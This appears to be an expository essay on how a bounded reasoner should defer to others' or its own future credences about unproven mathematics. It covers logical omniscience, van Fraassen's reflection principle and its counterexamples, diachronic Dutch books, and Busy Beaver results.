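# Deferring to other reasoners' or future selves' credences on unproven mathematics

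## Uncertainty about mathematics and what deference means

A reasoner defers when it bases its degree of belief in a statement on what another reasoner believes, or on what it expects to believe itself after more thought. People often do this about the weather and their health. Mathematics differs because settling a mathematical statement requires no new facts about the world. A reasoner who accepts the axioms already has everything the answer depends on, and lacks only the time or ingenuity to derive it. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have asked when such a reasoner should adopt the probabilities of one who has thought for longer, and what it can consistently believe about its own later conclusions.

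*Pi-high computing achievement* (Guinness World Records, 2026) reports that StorageReview and Micron Technology reached the 314-trillionth decimal digit of π after nearly 110 days of constant computation on a single server. A person with a notebook, P, cannot repeat that computation. P has no reason to favour any of the ten possible digits, so P gives a probability of 10 per cent to the statement that the digit is a 7. Another person, Q, has the output of the computation and reports a probability of 97 per cent, leaving 3 per cent for a disc error or a slip in counting the places. What should P now believe?

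The natural answer is 97 per cent, which is correct under the right conditions. But P needs some view of how Q's reports relate to the truth. P must also be able to assign a fact of arithmetic a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which standard probability theory does not allow.

### Logical uncertainty

P's 10 per cent is a credence, a degree of belief in a statement written as a number from 0 to 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for having an intermediate credence. You might know a computer's program but not have seen its output. You may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss you missed, in which case only looking at the coin will help. Or you may be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and you have not done the calculation. The second case is logical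 uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know, and thinking alone can remove it.

Probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well, but not uncertainty about the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1+1=2. A coherent reasoner, meaning one that obeys all the laws of probability, must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the coherent credence in φ is 0. In neither case can a coherent reasoner have a credence of 10 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. It is usually called the problem of logical omniscience,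 because a coherent reasoner has to know every consequence of what it believes, which bounded reasoners, with limited time and memory, never do.

The standard defence of the probability laws makes matters worse for P. It holds that anyone who breaks the laws will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose P gives 10 per cent credence to the digit being a 7, and sells a ticket for ten cents that pays a dollar if it is. If the digit is a 7, a buyer who has seen the output gains ninety cents and could not have lost, because the digit is mathematically fixed. By the usual definition, P has accepted a Dutch book. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the victim lacks. The test therefore counts P as irrational for lacking the computing power to find the digit, which is a good reason to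 think it is the wrong test for bounded reasoners.

One repair is to enforce the law about implications only after the reasoner has proved the implication. Ian Hacking suggested a version of this in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what P's credence should be before the proof is found, so 10 per cent and 99 per cent would be equally acceptable. For late digits of π, a sensible supplement is to set the credence in a statement, lacking better knowledge, to the proportion of similar statements that turn out true. This idea goes back at least to Leonard Savage in 1967. For a famous conjecture, it is much less clear which statements count as similar. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, published in 2014, many people felt more confident of the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but it is hard to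 say how much more confident they should have been. Logical inductors, the reasoning procedures that *Logical Induction* introduced, are one attempt at a general answer.

A bigger computer would not solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich set of axioms. Anything that runs as a program is therefore incoherent somewhere, including Q, which has only worked out more of the consequences than P has.

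One can reasonably ask P for coherence only over small sets of statements whose relations P can see. P cannot work out the digit but knows that it has exactly one value, so P's credences in the ten possible values should add up to 1.

### Three kinds of open question

What Q's extra thinking is worth to P depends on the question. Sorting the questions takes a little logic.

A theory is a collection of axioms together with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Peano arithmetic is the usual theory of the whole numbers, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is much stronger and covers most ordinary mathematics. A proof in a theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a machine can check it. Logicians write Γ ⊢ φ for "the theory Γ proves φ". A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is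 sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness guarantees consistency, because a statement and its negation are never both true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

Turing machines provide examples of every kind of question. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. Its number of states measures the size of the table. For any such machine, we can ask whether it ever halts when started on a blank tape.

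Sometimes a longer computation settles the question. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a modern computer can easily run it to the end. Late digits of π can also be computed this way. In these cases, Q's advantage over P is computing time, and we can estimate how much more P would need.

By contrast, running a machine that never halts does not reveal that it never will. Showing that requires a proof. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, who goes by the name Skelet, listed 43 five-state machines that his program could not classify. One of them, Skelet #17, resisted every known method of analysis until Xu (2024) proved that it never halts, in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*. Before that, a blind search through all possible proofs would eventually have found one, but nobody could have set a limit on how long it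 would take or guaranteed that a proof existed. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) completed the work in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* by proving that no five-state machine that halts runs for longer than Marxen and Buntrock's. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this, which shows that an expert's credence about what is provable can be badly wrong.

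The accepted axioms leave some questions undecided. Programmers have built a 748-state machine that searches ZF's proofs for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by a theorem of Gödel's, ZF cannot prove that it does. If ZF is also sound, it cannot prove that the machine halts either, because that would be false. The machine also shows that a theory can be consistent without being sound. If ZF is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "the 748-state machine halts", even though that axiom is false.

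It is often impossible to tell whether the axioms settle a question. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts if and only if the conjecture is false. If it is false, running the machine for long enough will find a counterexample. If it is true, someone may yet find a proof, or ZF may not contain one. P should therefore not assume that a source who thinks for long enough will become certain. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) report in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a logical inductor's credence in a statement the axioms neither prove nor refute converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If P waits for such a source to have a proof of the statement, P will never defer to it.

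### Four forms of deference

"P defers to Q" can mean several things of differing strength. P(φ) is P's credence in φ, and Q(φ) is Q's. P usually does not know Q(φ) in advance but has an expectation of it, E[Q(φ)], which is the average of the values Q might report, each weighted by P's credence that Q will report it.

| Form | What it requires of P |
|---|---|
| Matching in expectation | P(φ) = E[Q(φ)] |
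| Conditional matching | P(φ given Q(φ) = r) = r, for every value r that P thinks possible |
| Threshold form | P(φ given Q(φ) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every t that P thinks Q might reach |
| Accepting proofs | P accepts φ on learning that Q has proved φ |

The natural answer about the digit of π assumed conditional matching, which means that someone who hears 97 per cent should believe the claim to 97 per cent. When Q is P's own future self, conditional matching becomes the reflection principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) states that principle with the explicit proviso that P must give the report Q(φ) = r a probability above zero. The table needs the same proviso, because the conditional credence is otherwise undefined.

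Matching in expectation and the threshold form both follow from conditional matching, in one line each (supposing that Q can report only finitely many values):

P(φ) = Σ P(Q(φ) = r) × P(φ given Q(φ) = r) = Σ P(Q(φ) = r) × r = E[Q(φ)]

P(φ given Q(φ) ≥ t) = Σ P(Q(φ) = r given Q(φ) ≥ t) × r ≥ t, since every r in this sum is at least t.

The equation for expectations restricts P's credences before Q reports. Suppose P's credence in "the digit is a 7" is 10 per cent, and P thinks that Q will report either 97 per cent or 1 per cent. P must then give the high report a probability of 9.375 per cent, because only that weight makes the two reports average 10 per cent.

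These derivations use the laws of probability. P violates those laws somewhere because it is logically uncertain, but the derivations only require P to be coherent about φ and the possible reports, which is possible without knowing whether φ is true. Full coherence would make deference impossible. A fully coherent P would already assign credence 1 or 0 to "the digit is a 7" and would keep that credence whatever Q reported, so conditional matching would fail for every report strictly between 0 and 1.

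Matching in expectation is weaker than conditional matching, and it permits "deference" to a source that is reliably wrong. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that carries over to the digit of π. P's credence that the digit is odd is 0.5, and P knows that Q's credence in "odd" will be 0.2 if the digit is odd and 0.8 if it is even, perhaps because Q has made a sign error. The expected value of Q's report is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which matches P's own credence. Yet if Q reports 0.8, P should be certain that the digit is even. The threshold form excludes this source, because P's credence in "odd", given a report of at least 0.8, is 0.

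A second example from Dorst and colleagues separates the forms in the other direction. Let Q's credence in "odd" be 0.9 if the digit is odd and 0.2 if it is even. These reports always lean the right way but are too cautious, since P can infer the true answer from either one. The threshold form holds for both "odd" and "even". Conditional matching fails because a report of 0.9 should make P certain that the digit is odd. Matching in expectation also fails, because the expected report is 0.55 and P's credence is 0.5. P would still be foolish to ignore Q, and the threshold form has the advantage that it lets P rely on a source whose numbers P would not copy.

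Accepting Q's proofs does not depend on how confident Q is. If Q gives credence 1 to exactly the statements it has proved, accepting its proofs is the same as conditional matching at r = 1. P can accept Q's proofs while ignoring Q's hunches, which would be reasonable with many mathematicians.

Hearing that Q has been proved is very different from having a proof one can check, and the history of small Turing machines includes many cases in between. Brady's published solution of the four-state case rested partly on printouts of the last stubborn machines, which he had examined "to the author's satisfaction". Georgiev's program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. Joachim Hertel claimed in 2008 to have proved by hand that 900 five-state machines never halt, but as far as Blanchard and colleagues know, he did not release the proofs. Readers had to decide how much to trust the person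 making each claim. For the final result, the collaborators wrote a proof covering 181,385,789 machines in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. Anyone can rerun the check, so readers no longer need to know whether the contributors were careful or honest, or even who they were (some are anonymous). The same proof confirmed Brady's four-state answer, so those who had taken his word for it were right, though they had weaker evidence.

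A bare credence of 97 per cent gives P nothing to inspect, so its value as evidence depends entirely on what P believes about Q. Once P has checked a proof, P no longer needs to trust Q, but must still trust the checking program and the axioms. Suppose Q sends P a flawless proof of φ in ZF plus the axiom that the 748-state machine halts. The conclusion may still be false. P has learned that φ follows from Q's axioms, but to conclude that φ is true, P must also believe that Q's theory is sound, at least as regards φ.

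## The reflection principle and deference to one's future credences

P knows more about P's own later self than about any other source. Suppose P plans to spend a month on an unproven conjecture. P cannot predict what credence the work will lead to, but can ask what today's credence should be, supposing that next month's will be 0.9. In his 1984 article "Belief and the Will", Bas van Fraassen answered that it should be 0.9.

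### The 1984 principle and its generalisation

Let P(A) be P's present credence in a statement A, and Pₜ(A) the credence P will have at a later time t. The reflection principle requires that

P(A given Pₜ(A) = r) = r

whenever P gives "Pₜ(A) = r" a probability above zero. This is conditional matching with the later self as the source, so matching in expectation follows from it. If P is certain that next month's credence will be 0.9, it should be 0.9 now.

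Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, derived this rule from a more general one. He argued that your present opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to hold about it by time t. In his example, a weather forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure overnight for the morning news. Suppose someone studies the forecaster's manual and finds that the morning figure will be below 20 per cent whatever data arrive overnight. The evening forecast is then defective even if it rains, because people who must decide in the evening whether to carry an umbrella use it as the best available estimate of the morning forecast, and it is predictably too high. The general rule also covers people without exact credences, such as someone who thinks rain is at least twice but at most three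 times as likely as not.

For a single mathematical statement, the general rule can be very weak. If P will see the computed digit of π tomorrow, the later credence in "the digit is a 7" will be close to 0 or close to 1, and almost any present credence lies between those. The rule becomes stronger because van Fraassen applies it to estimates of quantities as well as to credences. Let q be 0 if Pₜ(A) is not r. If Pₜ(A) is r, let q be 1 − r when A is true and −r when A is false. At time t, P's estimate of q will be 0 in every case, since r(1 − r) − (1 − r)r = 0. The range of possible later estimates therefore contains only 0, so today's estimate must be 0 too:

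(1 − r) × P(A and Pₜ(A) = r) − r × P(not-A and Pₜ(A) = r) = 0

Rearranging this gives the 1984 principle. The derivation assumes that P will know at time t what P's credence is, which some critics deny.

Neither rule requires P to think the later credence will be accurate. P may expect to be overconfident on some occasions and underconfident on others, as long as P cannot foresee an error in a particular direction.

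### Stating a credence as a commitment

Van Fraassen bases his defence of the principle on what people do when they state a credence, rather than on the claim that people usually know more later. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, contrast his view, voluntarism, with descriptivism. Descriptivists take "my credence in A is 0.9" to describe the speaker's state of mind, much as "my pulse is 70" describes the speaker's body, while voluntarists think the speaker is making a commitment, as in a promise.

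Van Fraassen illustrates the difference with a marriage proposal. The woman answers that she fully intends to marry her suitor, and that, according to statistics, 78 per cent of such intentions end in marriage when nothing outside the person's control intervenes. Both parts of the answer may be true, but the suitor still has a problem, because she is treating her own intention as evidence for predicting what she will do.

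Van Fraassen compares violations of reflection to Moore's paradox. "It will rain tomorrow, and I do not believe that it will" may well be true, but nobody can coherently believe it. Similarly, suppose P thinks that A is 60 per cent likely even assuming that P's future credence in A will be only 0.3. This breaks no law of probability. But van Fraassen holds that anyone who forms opinions is committed to standing behind the way they will revise them, and P has refused to do so.

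This explains why a violation sounds so odd in the first person. But it is a weaker reason to adopt the later credence, because a commitment to reason well gives P information about A only if P can keep it.

### A Dutch book spread over two days

In 1984 van Fraassen also gave a diachronic Dutch book argument, in which the bets are made at different times. Let D be the statement "tomorrow my credence in A will be 0.3". Suppose P's credence in D is 0.5 and P's credence in A given D is 0.6, although reflection requires 0.3. Suppose also that P accepts any bet at a price P considers fair at the time.

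Today the bookie sells P a ticket on A for 0.60. It pays 1 if A is true, but if D is false, the bookie refunds the price instead. P considers this fair because P's credence in A given D is 0.6. The bookie also sells P a ticket on D for 0.10, which pays 0.20 if D is true. That price is fair because 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. If D is true, P's credence in A tomorrow will be 0.3, and P will then be willing to sell the ticket on A back for 0.30.

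| Transaction | P's gain if D is true | P's gain if D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket on A for 0.60, sell it back for 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 (refund) |
| Buy the ticket on D for 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Whether A is true makes no difference, because P no longer holds the ticket on A when it pays out. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, chooses stakes that make the loss the same whether or not D is true. With these credences, P would pay 0.15 for a ticket that pays 0.30 if D is true, and would lose 0.15 overall either way. If P's credence in A given D had been below 0.3, the bookie would have taken the other side of every bet.

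Unlike the bookie who had seen the digits of π, this one doesn't need to know anything about A, and only has to find out P's new credence tomorrow. So we can't dismiss the argument by saying that the bookie exploits P's lack of computing power.

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on bets, because he thought they brought in a possibly oversimplified theory of decision, but he kept them as illustrations. In one, a boy values a block at three marbles and knows that in a year he will value a marble at three blocks. He sells three marbles for one block, buys them back a year later for nine blocks, and so loses eight blocks through two exchanges that each seemed fair to him.

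### Ulysses, the drug and the forgotten dinner

The counterexamples describe people who can foresee a change in their beliefs and seem right to resist it in advance. Before he hears the sirens, Ulysses thinks steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects that during the song he will think it leads to peace and happiness. If he thinks there is an even chance that he will be wholly persuaded, then by the reflection principle he should be half persuaded already. Ulysses ties himself to the mast because he rejects the premise that he will form his later opinions by methods he now accepts.

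In David Christensen's 1991 example, a drug called LSQ makes people believe, to degree 0.99, that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain today that you will have taken it by tomorrow, the reflection principle requires you to be almost sure today that you can fly. Christensen called obeying reflection in some cases "downright stupid", and it is hard to disagree about this one. The example challenges the premise that a later credence carries information about the thing believed, because LSQ produces the belief without any persuasion and whether or not people can fly.

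William Talbott's case, also from 1991, involves ordinary forgetting rather than a drug or faulty reasoning. You are eating spaghetti. By some later date you will have forgotten this dinner, but you will remember that you eat spaghetti on about one evening in ten. Your credence that you ate it tonight will then be 0.10, which will be quite reasonable given what you remember. Yet you should not lower your credence to 0.10 while looking at the plate. The false premise here is that the later self will have all the evidence the present self has. A mathematician who has just checked a long proof may likewise remember, ten years on, only that long proofs often contain mistakes.

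Frank Arntzenius showed in 2003 that the possibility of losing a memory can be enough to make the reflection principle fail. In his example, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of mountains. You go through the mountains and see them, so you are certain of your route. When you arrive, your memories will be accurate, but your credence that you came through the mountains will fall to 0.5, because you would have the same memories if you had gone by sea.

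A bookie could make money from the spaghetti eater, who tonight values a ticket that pays a dollar if "I ate spaghetti" is true at nearly a dollar, but will later sell it for ten cents. The loss comes from forgetting, and following the reflection principle by lowering tonight's credence to 0.10 would not prevent it. The spaghetti eater would then be willing to sell the ticket for ten cents tonight, while looking at the spaghetti.

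Van Fraassen replies to such cases with a dilemma. Suppose a scientist's team has discovered that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and he knows his own diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. If he will still be in control of his opinions, he should resolve to change his mind about materialism only for good reasons, and then he has no grounds for predicting that he will become a materialist. If the deficiency will destroy that control, whatever he says about materialism in five years will be no more his opinion than something he mutters in his sleep, so Reflection, which concerns his later opinions, does not apply. The LSQ case is of this second kind, and so is the sirens' song if it is strong enough.

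The dilemma handles extreme cases better than ordinary ones. Van Fraassen mentions a diner who, after drinking heavily, speaks confidently of driving home. The confidence is surely the diner's own, and it is predictably too high. Van Fraassen replies to a similar case that nobody is quite sure what drink will do, since it sometimes makes people underconfident. But the principle states an exact equality, which fails if one expects even a slight bias on average.

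For forgotten meals, he suggests instead that a year from now you should have a definite opinion about how often you ate the food in question but no definite credence about any particular day. This saves the principle, because a completely vague opinion covers the whole range from 0 to 1, which includes whatever you believe today. But someone who remembers eating spaghetti one evening in ten has an excellent reason for a credence of 0.10 that they ate it on a particular evening. A rule against such credences would also stop P from using the known error rate of long proofs to judge a proof whose details P has forgotten.

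Richard Jeffrey proposed limiting the principle to changes of mind that the person regards as reasonable. Van Fraassen resisted this because it revised the principle, and he wanted to defend it as it stood. In the LSQ case they disagree mostly about wording, since Jeffrey would exclude the drugged opinion and van Fraassen would deny that it is an opinion. Jeffrey's version handles the drinker better, because the drinker does have an opinion, and it should be given less weight.

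### Allowing for expected errors

Briggs works out how large the discount should be. Suppose P's later credence in A will be r. For each body of evidence P might then have, P can ask how far r would exceed the credence that this evidence supports by P's present standards. Let W stand for a possible body of evidence together with the fact that Pₜ(A) = r. The expected excess is

Dᵣ = Σ P(W given Pₜ(A) = r) × [r − P(A given W)]

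and the rule that Briggs calls Distorted Reflection is

P(A given Pₜ(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Briggs applies the rule to an example of Patrick Maher's. A magician called Persi will tell you how a fair coin landed, and he is so eloquent that you will become certain he is right. You are now 90 per cent sure that he knows the outcome, and you think he will guess if he does not. Suppose he talks quickly when he guesses, but you will be too charmed to take this into account. Supposing you become certain of heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knew and your certainty is warranted, and a 10 per cent chance that he guessed and the evidence supports only 0.5. The expected excess is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Your credence in heads, supposing that you will be certain of it tomorrow, should therefore be 0.95. P could make the same calculation for a lemma if P expects to be certain of it by tomorrow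 and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the certainty will come from a slip, with the evidence supporting only 0.5.

In the LSQ case, if no likely evidence could support a high credence that you can fly, and the drugged belief is irrelevant to whether you can, the expected excess is 0.99 minus your present credence. Subtracting it from 0.99 leaves your present credence unchanged. Briggs also considers a version in which God might announce that you can fly, which would justify a credence of 0.99. Suppose the announcement has a probability of 0.1 per cent, you have a 10 per cent chance of taking LSQ, and your credence that you can fly should be 0.001 without the announcement. On learning that you will be 99 per cent sure you can fly, you should then raise your credence to about 0.011. The increase is small because the drug is a far more likely explanation of the belief than the announcement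 is.

The expected excess can also be zero when P expects to make large errors, if the overestimates and underestimates cancel. Briggs finds this pattern in Green and Hitchcock's character "Rational Joe", who knows that he sometimes misjudges his evidence but expects to err equally in both directions. Joe satisfies the original principle, but Briggs considers this a lucky coincidence.

Distorted Reflection follows from the laws of probability alone, and writing out the definition of Dᵣ reduces it to an identity. Like Bayes's theorem, it is useful because it breaks a difficult credence into parts that may be easier to estimate. P still has to estimate how often P's certainties come from slips, and what the evidence would support in each case.

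### Why the Dutch book does not settle the matter

Even people who care little about reflection have reason to find the fault in its Dutch book argument, because a very similar argument supports conditionalization, a much more widely accepted rule. On learning E and nothing stronger, a person who conditionalizes takes their old P(A given E) as their new credence in A. If a Dutch book with bets on two different days can support a bad principle, it may be poor support for conditionalization too.

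Van Fraassen held that conditionalization and reflection should be accepted together, because anyone who conditionalizes automatically satisfies reflection. Suppose P will learn exactly one of the statements E₁, E₂ and so on, and will conditionalize on it. P's future credence in A will then be one of P(A given E₁), P(A given E₂) and so on. By the laws of probability, P's present credence in A is an average of these, so it must lie within their range.

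Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argues that neither conditionalization nor reflection entails the other. The averaging argument concerns the credences a person would reach by conditionalizing, whereas reflection concerns the credences the person thinks they may reach. Someone who always conditionalizes perfectly but wrongly suspects that somebody has put LSQ in their coffee violates reflection. Conversely, someone whose credences satisfy reflection today may still respond badly to tomorrow's evidence. Weisberg finds that connecting the two principles requires poor assumptions about how well people know their own credences.

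P can therefore keep conditionalization and give up reflection, but the Dutch book still needs an explanation. Christensen's explanation was that a conflict between one's beliefs on Monday and Tuesday is no worse than a conflict between two people. Briggs thinks this proves too much, since nobody could plan or draw inferences over time without agreeing with their later self more than with a stranger. Briggs's own explanation is that a person who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, while someone who merely believes that they have such a pair of beliefs is self-doubting. The self-doubter must be wrong about something, but may have good evidence for the doubt, and what they suspect is not contradictory.

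To distinguish incoherence from self-doubt, Briggs holds fixed the bets that a person actually makes and asks how they would turn out in other situations, including ones where the person would have had different beliefs. Bets that lose in every situation reveal incoherence. In the case above where D is false, P never sells the ticket on A and loses 0.10. But if A and D were both true, the two tickets P bought today would have gained 0.40 and 0.10. The bets do not lose in every situation, so by this test P is only self-doubting. The Dutch book against people who fail to conditionalize does reveal incoherence by this test, provided that they cannot be mistaken about their evidence.

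The philosopher Anna Mahtani found a difficulty with this. Suppose P will also learn, infallibly, whether tomorrow's credence in A is 0.3. Briggs's test considers only situations where what P learns is true, so it now excludes the situations that kept P from counting as incoherent. P would count as incoherent for expecting to take LSQ and to know afterwards what it had done. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, agrees that this is the wrong verdict and looks for the fault elsewhere.

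Rescorla points out that the bookie has to know P's credence tomorrow without any possibility of error. If D is true but the bookie thinks it is false, the bookie will not offer to buy back the ticket on A. P then keeps both tickets and gains 0.50 if A is true. P may not be able to tell the bookie the right answer either, because people misjudge their own beliefs. A defence lawyer, for example, might talk himself into thinking that he doubts his client's guilt. If such errors are counted among the possible outcomes, the loss is no longer certain.

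Rescorla also proves that no better set of bets exists. He considers cases where exactly one statement on a list is true, and P and the bookie both become certain of the same statement on it, which may be false. A person who obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes is then safe from a sure loss, even if they violate reflection. Anyone who updates in another way remains exposed to one. With the numbers above, if P became certain of D and conditionalized, P's credence in A would be 0.6. P would be mistaken about P's own credence, but would refuse to sell the ticket on A for 0.30.

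This removes the support that the Dutch book seemed to give reflection as a rule for human beings, but it is a less satisfying explanation of what is wrong with the rule. Rescorla concedes that the bets may well work against someone who knows their own credences perfectly and regards error about them as impossible. He is untroubled because no such people exist. But perfect knowledge of one's credences would not make a drugged belief better evidence about flying. If such a person expected to take LSQ, they would lose money on the bets, and it would still be foolish for them to adopt the drugged credence in advance. The better lesson seems to be that a foreseeable failure of judgement or memory can lead to a foreseeable loss, and that one cannot repair the failure by adopting the resulting beliefs early.

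### The principle for changes that count as learning

Spohn (2023) describes it as well known by now that reflection holds only under restrictions. The proposed restrictions resemble one another. Briggs lists Ned Hall's, that you expect true evidence and a rational response to it; Simon Evnine's, that you know your beliefs will improve; and Adam Elga's, that you trust both your future memory and your future judgement. In each version, the principle applies if P regards the coming change as learning:

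If P is certain that P's credences will change before time t only by learning, then P(A given Pₜ(A) = r) = r.

Briggs states and proves one exact version of the principle. The agent must be certain that, whatever evidence she receives, she will keep her current conditional credences given that evidence, and that she will never become sure of false evidence. The proof also assumes that she knows her own credences and will receive exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence. A later credence of r in A can then arise only from evidence B for which her current credence in A given B is already r. Her current credence in A, given that her later credence will be r, is an average over all such B, so it is also r. LSQ and the forgotten dinner violate the condition about conditional credences, so the principle does not apply to them.

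Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that one can represent a shift from present credences to a set of possible later ones as conditioning on evidence if and only if a general form of reflection connects them. Accepting reflection for a foreseen change therefore amounts to being able to model the change as a response to evidence, even if nobody can say in advance what the evidence will be.

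The restricted principle still has consequences that people may dislike. Luc Bovens imagined a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in that position come to doubt their discoveries, with good reason, within three months. Briggs thinks the scientist should be less confident now, rather than wait for the contrary evidence to arrive, provided that they expect that evidence to be true and not misleading. The same goes for someone who has just found what looks like a proof of a famous conjecture. If they think it 90 per cent likely that careful checking will bring their credence in the conjecture down to 0.01, then however convincing the proof looks, their credence today cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109.

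Rescorla doubts that any weakened principle will be both well supported and interesting for people like us, since we can rarely be certain that we will be rational in the future. Mathematics raises a further difficulty, because Briggs's proof covers a person who learns by receiving evidence and conditionalizing on it. Someone who spends a month proving lemmas may receive no new evidence about the world, and a coherent reasoner would have given each lemma a credence of 1 from the start.

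## When beliefs change by thinking rather than by new evidence

Suppose P spends the month proving a lemma, L, and then conditionalizes on it. P's new credence in the conjecture A is P(A and L) divided by P(L). If P is coherent, P(L) was already 1 and P(A and L) equals P(A), so the new credence equals the old one. The proof that reflection holds for people who conditionalize still works here, but only because conditionalizing on L changes none of P's credences.

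To extend reflection to mathematics, we need an account of what P learns by thinking. The account must also leave P coherent enough for the averaging arguments to work.

### Treating theorems as news

I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thought alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic", and illustrated them with chess. The rules determine whether White can force a win from a given position, yet players revise their estimates as they analyse it. Good's account describes this accurately, but it does little to distinguish sound revisions from unsound ones. For example, a player who finds a refutation of White's best move and becomes more confident that White can win also has a dynamic probability.

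Hacking weakened the test for coherence. His 1967 article *Slightly more realistic personal probability* notes that the standard theory requires anyone betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person, P, knows. P cannot rule out any of the ten digits, so a credence of 10 per cent in each is acceptable. Credences of 12 per cent in each fail the test because P would pay $1.20 for ten tickets, exactly one of which pays a dollar, and can see the loss without knowing the digit. A computation or proof eliminates some of the possibilities, and P conditionalizes on what remains. If P can list the possible results, today's credence is an average of the credences they would produce, just as with ordinary evidence.

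But this standard is loosest for people who have thought least. Someone who has never noticed that two of their opinions conflict cannot rule out that both are right, so holding both does not violate the standard.

Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal came out of a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein found, in 1915, that general relativity accounted for it. His discovery seems to have been a good reason for greater confidence in the theory, even though the anomaly itself was not new evidence. Garber therefore added sentences of the form "A implies B" to the reasoner's language and treated each as a single unit. Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", does not analyze the internal structure of such a unit, so a reasoner who obeys only propositional logic can be unsure whether it is true. Garber also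 required the reasoner to be certain of B on the supposition that A is true and that A implies B.

Under Garber's rules, proving an implication counts as learning something. Suppose P already knows a numerical pattern E and has a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture C. P thinks the chance that C implies E is 80 per cent if C is true and 40 per cent if C is false. When P proves the implication, P's credence in C rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. But Garber's rules don't require P to choose those numbers. If the 80 and the 40 were swapped, the same proof would lower P's credence to one third.

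Garber's reasoner must also know every truth of propositional logic, which is a lot to ask. A truth table for a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ rows, and every known method of checking whether a formula is always true takes exponentially long in the worst cases. P also needs to know in advance which implications the month's work might establish, but much mathematical work produces nothing as definite as an implication. For example, P may only come to feel that a line of attack keeps failing for the same reason.

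### Leaving the learning process unspecified

Richard Jeffrey had long argued that people can learn without becoming certain of anything. A glimpse of a cloth by candlelight may raise your credence that it is green from 0.3 to 0.7, even if you can't state exactly what you saw. Brian Skyrms called the general case black-box learning. P specifies only that P's credence in A will have some later value, Y, without describing what will happen during the month. Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) includes among such learners someone who is "just going to think about some topic", which makes the approach look promising for mathematics.

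Huttegger has three derivations of the reflection rule, P(A given Y = r) = r, for black-box learning. He reads one, the Dutch book argument, as a diagnosis. The bets show that a person has set two different prices on what is, by their own standards, the same bet, but they don't show which price to change. Ulysses, who already thinks the sirens will make him irrational, can accept this diagnosis and still have no reason to adjust his present beliefs. The argument then supports the more modest conclusion that a person cannot consistently violate reflection while expecting to form the later credence rationally.

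Huttegger's second derivation starts from accuracy. Suppose P's later credence will be 0.9 or 0.2, with equal probability, and P now thinks that A is 70 per cent likely in the first case and 20 per cent likely in the second. Let the inaccuracy of a credence be the square of its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If P ends up at 0.9, P's expected inaccuracy, by present standards, is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. A credence of 0.7 in the same situation would have an expected inaccuracy of only 0.21. In general, if p is P(A given Y = r), a credence of c has the expected inaccuracy

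p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

which is smallest when c = p. Moving from 0.9 to 0.7 would not require the later self to know anything more about A. It would only have to notice that its credence had reached 0.9 and correct for that. P can therefore regard r as the best use of what the later self knows only if r = p, which is reflection. Huttegger proves the same result for every measure in a large family, whose defining feature is that people expect their own current estimate to be more accurate than any other fixed number.

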